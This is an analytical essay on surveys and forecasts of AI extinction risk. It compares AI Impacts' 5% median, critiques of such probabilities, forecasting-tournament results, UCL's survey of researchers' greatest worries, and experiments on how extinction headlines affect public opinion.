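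AI Impacts could fix this by asking for the two probabilities separately. For now, the nearest comparison is with the AI experts in Karger and colleagues' tournament. Their median for extinction alone was 3%, compared with 5% for the 100-year version of AI Impacts' broader question. But the tournament group was small, and the 95% confidence interval around its median runs from about 0.5% to 10%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

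## Disputes over whether the percentages mean anything

The median from the AI Impacts survey would summarize guesses about something that has never happened even if every invited researcher had replied and nobody had objected to the wording. Some critics think this makes it worthless for policy. Others suspect that people write "5%" when they only mean "unlikely", and one experiment gives them some reason to.

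### What a probability can rest on

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), makes the fullest case against the numbers. The two Princeton computer scientists write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence. They think people forget to ask for evidence about AI because a percentage looks like the product of a method. They object to governments using extinction forecasts, since a government that limits what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, but they accept such forecasts as an academic exercise.

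A forecaster can sometimes justify a probability by counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For AI extinction, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people could control it.

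A forecaster with no past cases can sometimes calculate a probability from a model. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event. The danger from AI depends on what people invent and how governments respond, and nobody has a tested model of either.

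The remaining possible reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's track record. Someone who has called many elections correctly deserves some trust about the next one, even without an explanation, but not about an unrelated question such as aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a habit of overestimating the probability of rare events barely affects an ordinary track record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

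They conclude that nobody could detect such a habit from the evidence, which goes too far. The enormous numbers come from mixing rare events with common ones. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events, about five should happen, and if none does, the forecaster has very probably been exaggerating. Researchers can run that kind of test on lightning deaths or bee stings but not on human extinction, so the objection about aliens and elections still holds.

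Narayanan and Kapoor criticize AI Impacts' survey by name for non-response bias. Their main complaint, which would apply even if everyone had replied, is that pooling many guesses cancels errors that point in different directions but not an error that everyone shares. They suspect AI researchers share one, because people often enter the field believing that AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that will find it easier to imagine the change being terrible. This is plausible, but researchers also have an obvious motive to think well of their own work. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find them less persuasive and leave them out, arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. They advise policymakers to ignore surveys of this kind.

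Amanda Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) puts the argument more bluntly. It appeared in her newsletter, Not-Ship, a week after Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% had alarmed people online. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasters can use physics and long records, but she thinks combining experts' guesses about extinction only turns many baseless numbers into one. To argue that experts guess no better than anyone else, she quotes a passage in which Grace and colleagues admit that specialists tend to forecast poorly. She omits their statements in the same section that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate and that AI researchers are among the people best placed to guess. She also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

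If these critics are right that the 5% is a hunch, it can't reassure anyone either. The critics aren't always consistent about this. Shendruk tells readers that it helps to remember this criticism whenever talk of doom spreads, but a lack of data about a danger is no reason to feel safer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and the first reader to comment on their essay asked how they could know that if forecasts are so unreliable. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but thought the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

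In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the use of numbers. She argued that people who state their beliefs as probabilities can later be held to account for their predictions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept this for forecasts that can be checked soon enough, such as those about test results or effects on jobs, but they dispute it for extinction.

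### "Five percent" as a way of saying "small"

While chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan described herself as an optimist about AI and gave her p(doom) as 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimistic. Khan was presumably using the number to describe her level of concern rather than to estimate a probability. If many of the surveyed researchers did the same, it would be a mistake to multiply their 5% by the world's population or compare it with a safety regulator's limits.

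The best evidence for this suspicion comes from the forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022. For comparison with the experts, they also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The graduates first estimated the risks as percentages. In a follow-up, Karger's team showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to estimate the same risks by filling in the X in "1 in X".

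| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. Karger described a further test in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). His team removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the new lowest number. Karger isn't sure whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or were trying to say that the risk was as low as anything they had been shown. Either way, their answers depended more on the list than on any probability they already had in mind.

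The lower numbers aren't obviously better than the higher ones. An estimate of 1 in 15 million covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, for the rest of the century. It implies that all of them together are less likely to end humanity than a given baby is to become president. The experiment also changed both the examples and the form of the answer. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20", so someone with a fixed sense of the danger might choose a smaller chance when answering in the "1 in X" form. That effect could hardly explain a factor of 600,000, and the examples probably account for most of the difference.

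Grace discusses the experiment in AI Impacts' FAQ. She argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5. If 5% means almost no risk, she adds, then answers of 10% and 50% need reinterpreting too, because it would be strange if many researchers sincerely held high estimates while hardly any held one near 5%. As far as she knows, nobody has repeated the experiment. She also says that people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, and have had more chances to compare the risk with other unlikely events, give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

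Her point about 0 and 1 is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that people start with a tiny number and round it. The graduates' median for extinction from any cause was exactly 5%, and it still dropped to 1 in 15 million. Most of them probably had no number in mind until asked. Her point about the higher answers is better, because although Khan shows that a person can mean 15% as a low figure, someone who writes 40% is surely not calling catastrophe almost impossible. The evidence from people who have thought a lot about the subject is harder to use, since worried people may think about it more.

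Machine-learning researchers also work with probabilities, which most college graduates don't, and Grace and colleagues suggest that this training might reduce the effect, though nobody knows by how much. When Karger gave his interview in 2024, his team hadn't tried the "1 in X" form on experts or superforecasters. AI Impacts calls its result robust because four differently worded questions produced similar medians. This shows that the result doesn't depend much on the wording, but respondents answered all four questions on a scale from 0 to 100, so the comparison didn't test the effect of changing the scale.

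Adding "within the next 100 years" to the survey's extinction question hardly changed the answers, which fits the suspicion fairly well. A deadline made far more difference in a later project of Karger's. He brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, and each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The sceptical group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, but gave a 30% chance over the next 1,000 years to a broader set of AI disasters, including extinction and the loss of at least half the population. The surveyed researchers may think that nearly all the danger falls within this century, which would be reasonable for people who expect HLMI by 2047. Or they may have given their general impression of the risk and paid little attention to the deadline.

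### How the tournament's forecasters have done

Much more work went into the tournament's estimates than into a 15-minute survey. Its 169 participants spent months forecasting and debating, with cash prizes for good explanations. If effort and debate could turn hunches about extinction into better-founded estimates, the tournament should have produced them.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
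| Median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, first answers | 6% | 0.5% |
| The same, final answers | 3% | 0.38% |
| Range of the middle half of final answers | 0.25% to 12% | near zero to 1% |
| Average chance given to four AI results that later happened | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' median halved but was still about eight times the superforecasters', and Karger warns against reading much into the change. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who ran the tournament, suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants sought evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

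Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that standard that month. The other three results in the table's last row were scores on tests of language models, and the experts' forecasts were closer on those too. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who must rely on one of the two groups should choose the superforecasters, because specialists tend to forecast worse. The experts did better on AI progress, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

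The scores also count against the claim that experts' hunches are no better than anyone else's. Educated members of the public did far worse than the tournament's participants, at a level that only about 3% of participants would have fallen below. The median of participants' forecasts was also considerably more accurate than their individual forecasts, which is the usual argument for surveying a crowd. But the typical participant did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change.

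The Forecasting Research Institute found essentially no correlation between a participant's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimate of long-run risk, so the scores can't be used to judge whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate of extinction risk. People who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger. The two sides in Karger's later project agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%). They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and an AI winning a mathematics medal is little evidence about that.

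### What the survey's authors claim for it

Grace and colleagues concede much of this. They write that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, and that when answers differ this much, few can be close to the truth. They also measured how much wording changes the survey's dates. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of existing, and the other half gave the chance that it would exist by a given year. The first method put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so the widely reported date of 2047 combines the two. They say such differences suggest that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide. They also say the "1 in X" effect might apply to their own respondents to some degree.

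They still think the guesses are worth having, and Grace gives two reasons in the FAQ. One is that policymakers can't avoid guessing. A government that speeds up or regulates a technology is relying on some guess about its harms and benefits, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. This is a good reason for officials to look at the survey. It doesn't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation, because a median doesn't include one, and an official who wanted to restrict AI would have to find the reasons elsewhere.

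Her other reason is that the answers show that confidence in AI's safety is not the field's default view. Their lack of a reference class or a model doesn't matter here, because even a hunch is good evidence of what someone thinks.

The "1 in X" experiment is a bigger threat to this defence. A researcher who writes 5% on one form and 1 in 30 million on another is, for all practical purposes, confident of safety, and the percentage hides that. It seems unlikely that most respondents are like that, given how many wrote 10% or more, and those people are enough to show that a large part of the field doesn't take safety for granted. The defence holds to that extent, but it doesn't establish the difference between 5% and 0.5%, on which both the comparison with regulators' limits and the relief at "only 5%" depend. AI Impacts could easily find out more by giving half of its next respondents the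 "1 in X" form with a few examples. If their median stayed near 1 in 20, it would be hard to keep arguing that "5%" just means "small".

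## Surveys that ask researchers what worries them

Surveys can avoid the dispute over what "5%" means by not asking for percentages. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% named existential risk. The team offered this as a corrective to talk of extinction, and at least one retelling turned it into a claim that only 3% of researchers worry about extinction at all. The survey doesn't show that, because it asked only for each researcher's greatest worry, and its result is compatible with a median extinction estimate of 5%.

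### How the UCL survey worked

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, set out to compare researchers' attitudes with the public's. They collected 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related sections of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. The articles had 165,226 authors. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

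This sample is broader than the one AI Impacts drew from six leading venues. It includes scientists from other fields who use AI tools, and social scientists who study AI. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government. The questionnaire was only in English, but respondents came from 92 countries, and a quarter of respondents were from the United States.

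Of the 4,260 people in the final dataset, 3,718 wrote something in the box for their greatest worry. The team tried sorting the answers with software, found it unhelpful and sorted them by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and went through the rest, assigning each answer to up to three. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in her article for Responsible AI UK that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The paper doesn't report whether a second person would have sorted the answers the same way.

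No worry dominated. The table gives the four most common categories, followed by the five closest to extinction.

| Category | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, with about 126 answers. Fewer respondents (1.4%) reported no worries; one wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software."

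### The categories next to extinction

Between 4% and 12% of researchers worry most about something like a loss of control. The last five rows add up to 12%, but that total counts an answer twice if it had two of these codes. The shares in the full table add up to about 137%, so the average answer had roughly 1.4 codes. If everyone in the four smaller groups also mentioned alignment or control, the combined share would be only 4%.

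Four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them, so few answers fell into more than one. With similar overlap, about 11% of answers would have at least one of the five extinction-related categories. I think the actual share is probably lower, because alignment and extinction are more likely to come up together than misuse and overuse.

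Some of these answers have little to do with catastrophe. The paper's example for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which is hardly a worry. But its example for disempowerment mentions the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is very close to the outcome in AI Impacts' extinction question. The comparable UCL share is therefore likely above 3.4%, though probably well short of 12%.

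### From "most worried" to "worried"

O'Donovan and colleagues report the result accurately in the body of the paper, as the share of researchers who were most worried about existential risk. Their abstract says more loosely that only 3% "prioritise" such risks, though respondents were naming a worry, not setting priorities. In a headline, Karanam asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and answers, "Our survey suggests not". Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), from a minor website, omits "most", so a claim about what worries researchers most becomes a claim about whether they worry at all.

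Karanam's article is more careful than its headline, which says researchers aren't concerned. She writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because the share was about the same in universities and industry and a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems. She takes this as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream, which fits poorly with the headline.

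O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase they take from Narayanan and Kapoor, rather than as potential superintelligence, though 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so some respondents may have had something fairly modest in mind. Those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

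When the survey's respondents weighed AI's benefits against its risks, 87% said the benefits were greater or the two were balanced, and only 9% said the risks were greater. These figures are better grounds for reassurance than the 3%, which does not directly measure respondents' views of the overall balance.

### Why three percent and five percent can both be right

The median probability that researchers give for extinction can't be worked out from the share who name it as their biggest worry, or vice versa. If a hundred researchers all gave extinction a 5% chance but worried most about misuse, the median would be 5% and nobody would name extinction. If three of them thought extinction was nearly certain and named it as their biggest worry, while the other 97 thought it was impossible, the median would be zero and 3% would name extinction.

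Asking for a single greatest worry also makes every worry look rare. More than 65% of the UCL respondents wanted some restriction on the text and images that companies use to train AI, yet only 1.1% named training data as their greatest worry. A large majority worried that AI would harm some people more than others, but only 3.8% named inequality. In AI Impacts' survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 8.8% of the UCL respondents named misinformation as their greatest worry, placing it third. A low percentage on the UCL question therefore doesn't show that researchers are unconcerned about a problem, whether it is the source of training data or extinction.

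The UCL result poses some difficulty for people who multiply 5% by the world's population. By that calculation, extinction outweighs almost any other harm, so researchers who believed their 5% and reasoned this way should have named extinction first, but evidently most didn't. They may have meant "5%" loosely, as critics of the percentages suspect, or they may worry more about harms that are likely and near. The UCL data can't separate these explanations, because nobody who named a worry also gave a probability.

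There is no such puzzle about the researchers with high estimates. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about one in ten respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25% or more. If only those people had put extinction or loss of control first, the share would have been around 10%, within the range of 4% to 12%. This is a rough check because the two surveys reached different people, but the figures are consistent.

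### The exchange with AI Impacts

O'Donovan and colleagues write that ESPAI's framing undermines the value of its findings because it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. They also argue that asking for probabilities reveals little about how diverse or uncertain researchers' views are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

The point about privileged knowledge is a good one, and the UCL survey avoids the problem by asking researchers about their own worries, on which they are the best available authorities even if they may be poor forecasters. The complaint about diversity is weaker, because Grace and colleagues published the full spread of answers and also asked about everyday harms. The disagreement was lost mostly in the headlines, and reducing 3,718 written answers to "only 3%" also leaves out a good deal.

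Katja Grace criticized the UCL survey in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025, after the team released its first results but before the 2026 paper. She noted that it was 53% larger than ESPAI but considered its method worse in most relevant ways. She put its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues give the UCL survey's rate as 7.6%, which differs from Grace's figure because the two are based on different counts.

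| Stage of the UCL survey | People | Share of those invited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received an invitation | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Wrote down a greatest worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

The UCL team's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while Grace's figure of 4% matches the number of people in the final analysis. ESPAI's 15% counts anyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the closer equivalent. Counting only people who finished, the rates were 5.3% for the UCL survey and 14% for ESPAI. Grace's 4% therefore exaggerates the gap, but ESPAI's response rate was still about twice as high on the first measure and more than twice as high on the second.

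The paper came out after she raised her other objections, and it answers some better than others. She said the team had not been transparent about how it chose its population, but the paper explains which articles it used, from which dates, and says the team picked the authors at random. She also pointed out that a fifth of completed surveys were missing from the analysis. According to the paper, the team kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, which presumably accounts for the 1,058 missing ones. It seems strange that so many people would finish a survey without consenting to it, but there's no obvious reason why they would hold unusual views on extinction.

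Grace's best objection is that O'Donovan and colleagues didn't report any effort to measure or reduce non-response bias. Their paper still doesn't compare people who replied with people who didn't, though they acknowledge that some self-selection is likely. In a footnote, they refer readers to Grace's FAQ, which they call an "interesting response" on the methods of both surveys.

Non-response bias matters less for the UCL result than for the 5% median, though. If researchers who worry most about existential risk were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 6.6%. If they were a third as likely, it would be just under 10%, and most researchers would still put something else first.

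### Agreeing that researchers should be concerned

Concern looks far more common when researchers only have to agree or disagree with a statement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI. According to the paper's abstract, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks"; the text and table give 77%.

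Agreeing with that statement implies little about a respondent's other views. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, just as an engineer can think the public exaggerates the danger of bridges collapsing and still expect other engineers to take it seriously.

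Field didn't limit "catastrophic" to extinction either. One respondent, asked about the top misconception, wrote that people expect catastrophe from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". That person could fully agree with the statement and still give extinction a probability of zero.

The sample is small. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, but he also wrote to PhD students, some of his LinkedIn connections and AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. The safety researchers made up only about a tenth of respondents, so even if all of them agreed with the statement, excluding them would lower the share who agreed only to about 75%. Field acknowledges that people already interested in the subject may have been more willing to reply.

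Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. In the results section, however, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Intelligibberish repeated the abstract's version and used it to suggest that most researchers are unworried because they haven't studied the question.

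The data give that explanation only modest support. People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Familiarity did not correlate significantly with agreeing that researchers should be concerned. People who were already worried may also have been more likely to read about the concept.

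### What the different questions can show

A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance, name misuse as the greatest worry, agree that colleagues should be concerned about catastrophe and oppose building AI at top speed. Each of these answers would count toward a different headline. The table's last row uses another UCL question, which Tech Brew (2025) reported when the first results came out.

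| Question | Result | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAI, 2023: probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment (general version) | Median of 5% | How likely respondents say the outcome is | How much it worries them beside other dangers |
| UCL, 2024: the one thing that most worries you about AI | 3.4% named existential risk | Which worry people put first | How many worry about extinction at all, or how likely they think it is |
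| Field, 2025: researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77–78% agreed | Whether people accept concern as part of the job | How large they think the risk is, or whether they mean extinction |
| UCL, 2024: AI should be developed as quickly as possible | About 40% disagreed, 29% agreed | Whether people favour maximum speed | Why they oppose it, or whether they want a halt |

A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, which O'Donovan and colleagues consider more robust than ESPAI, also found mixed views. Bao and her co-authors grouped respondents by how they saw risks and benefits together, rather than reporting a single worry or probability. The largest group, 41%, saw high risks and high benefits, while only 21% were simply positive. A researcher in the largest group could truthfully supply a quotation for either an alarming article or a reassuring one.

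### Signs of change since 2024

The UCL answers are more than two years old, and some people in the field have since spoken out more about the danger. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI's capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories were self-selected, so the statement doesn't show what share of employees agree. But it does add views from a group thinly represented in the UCL survey, where fewer than a quarter of respondents worked in industry or government.

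A month earlier, MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced a study under a headline almost opposite to Karanam's. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland had asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to prioritize AI risks. The two headlines needn't reflect a change of mind, because people filling in a blank box can leave out the catastrophic risks that people assessing a range of risks have to consider.

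In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, 35% preferred slower progress, so this could be a large shift in opinion. But the new survey's original report has proved hard to trace. Without knowing who answered and exactly what they were asked, nobody can tell whether researchers have changed their minds or a different group answered a different question.

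## What the figure does to public opinion

Nobody seems to have tested whether the five-percent median from AI Impacts' survey alarms people or calms them, or whether it changes what they want governments to do. In the closest experiments, headlines about extinction made people slightly more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and didn't consistently reduce their concern about everyday harms. Polls from September 2026, when two Anthropic researchers' warnings of extinction were in the news, found that most Americans see some risk, but the polls can't show how much any figure contributed to that view.

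### Experiments with extinction headlines

Critics of the coverage say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Scientific American reported this complaint in its article on the survey, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

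In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. The table shows the change in the average rating among people who had read the extinction headlines. "Capability" means how likely people thought AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. The last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

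| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
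| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The effect on beliefs about existential harm is real but small. An average rise of 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale equals about one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. It also reflects what people think AI could do, and someone can think AI could end humanity without expecting it to.

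The experiments show little sign that the headlines distracted participants from immediate harms. Six of the seven results for immediate harms are increases, including the only one that clearly survives the adjustment. The drop of 0.42 in May is what the critics would predict, but the larger June experiment found a slight rise. Participants also still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

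These experiments test only part of the complaint. The critics Scientific American described worried about research and regulation as well as individual attention, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave those questions open. Unlike a survey respondent, a government office with a fixed budget has to choose between problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews evidence on public and political attention and concludes that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", since interest in present harms has held steady or grown alongside interest in extinction. This is somewhat reassuring, but interest in present harms might have grown faster without competition from extinction.

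The experiments also provide very little evidence about the effect of the 5% figure. Hoes and Gilardi call it a "frequently cited fact" in their introduction, but each participant saw five headlines together, so even if one contained a percentage, its effect could not be separated from that of the other four. They also measured whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in the May experiment only, whether they supported rules for AI. Those results would be more relevant to policy, but the article's main text reports only the ratings.

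### Whether five percent is more or less than people expect

Without a direct test, a reasonable guess is that the figure moves people's own estimates towards 5%. That would alarm people who started lower and calm people who started higher.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people who gave a probability of extinction or similar disempowerment both before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Their median before the talk was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and the moderator, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, ran the survey, adapting the general version of AI Impacts' question.

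The college graduates in Karger and colleagues' study, by contrast, had put the risk of extinction from AI at 2% when asked for a percentage. If a member of each group heard the researchers' median of 5% and gave it the same weight as their own estimate, the graduate would go up from 2% to 3.5%, and the person at the book talk would come down from 50% to 27.5%. Real people rarely update this neatly, and many would ignore the number, but the example shows why the figure may alarm some people and reassure others.

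The Harvard survey is better evidence of how arguments affect opinion than of how numbers do. After an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the audience's average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Even so, 61% didn't change their answer. Since an hour with an advocate raised the average by only about six points, a percentage in a headline probably has less effect.

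Research on small probabilities suggests that people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%". Nearly all the headlines of January 2024 used the percentage, so headline writers may have unintentionally chosen the milder form.

The other relevant finding is that reference numbers probably explain most of the fall in the graduates' estimate from 2% to 1 in 30 million. A reader thinking of the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning might be shocked by 5%, which is 15,000 times as large, while someone who had just read an estimate of 10% or 25% might be relieved. Applying either finding to the survey is an inference, because neither comes from a study in which people read the researchers' median. Karger's experiment measured the estimates people gave, not how they felt about someone else's.

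An experiment could replace most of this guesswork at modest cost. Four groups would read the same short news item about the survey, one with no figure and the others with "5%", "1 in 20", or the statement that 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance. Suppose a single number had half the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's five headlines, and answers on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2. Then roughly 1,450 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The total, 5,800 people, is a little over half of what Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

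### September 2026

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade reached a larger audience than the survey's figure or any other. He gave it on X after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic there on September 8, 2026. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count showing that Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by September 10.

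Earlier warnings reached far fewer people than Coxon's post. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post with Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about a million. He also notes that Geoffrey Hinton had already put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. If a 10% figure were enough to cause an uproar, one should have happened years earlier, so the percentage can't have been the main cause.

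Some statements that week included no percentage. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, had warned of "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Hubinger had also said that current risks are low. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) included this qualification, but it was easy to overlook beside the 10%.

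Some of the coverage left out the survey's medians. Neither Lichtenberg's article nor Axios's explainer on the uproar mentions them. Axios instead quoted prominent individuals, as did Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, where the estimates ran from 10% to computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Scribner also cited a different survey, of 272 specialists, by MIT and the University of Queensland. Its respondents put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 as high as 21.5% for one category of risk, dangerous AI capabilities. Even false information, the lowest category on the chart, got 12.8%, which suggests that "catastrophic" meant something well short of extinction. Shendruk cited AI Impacts' paper that month, but only for its caveat that specialists tend to forecast poorly. Other outlets may have quoted the median.

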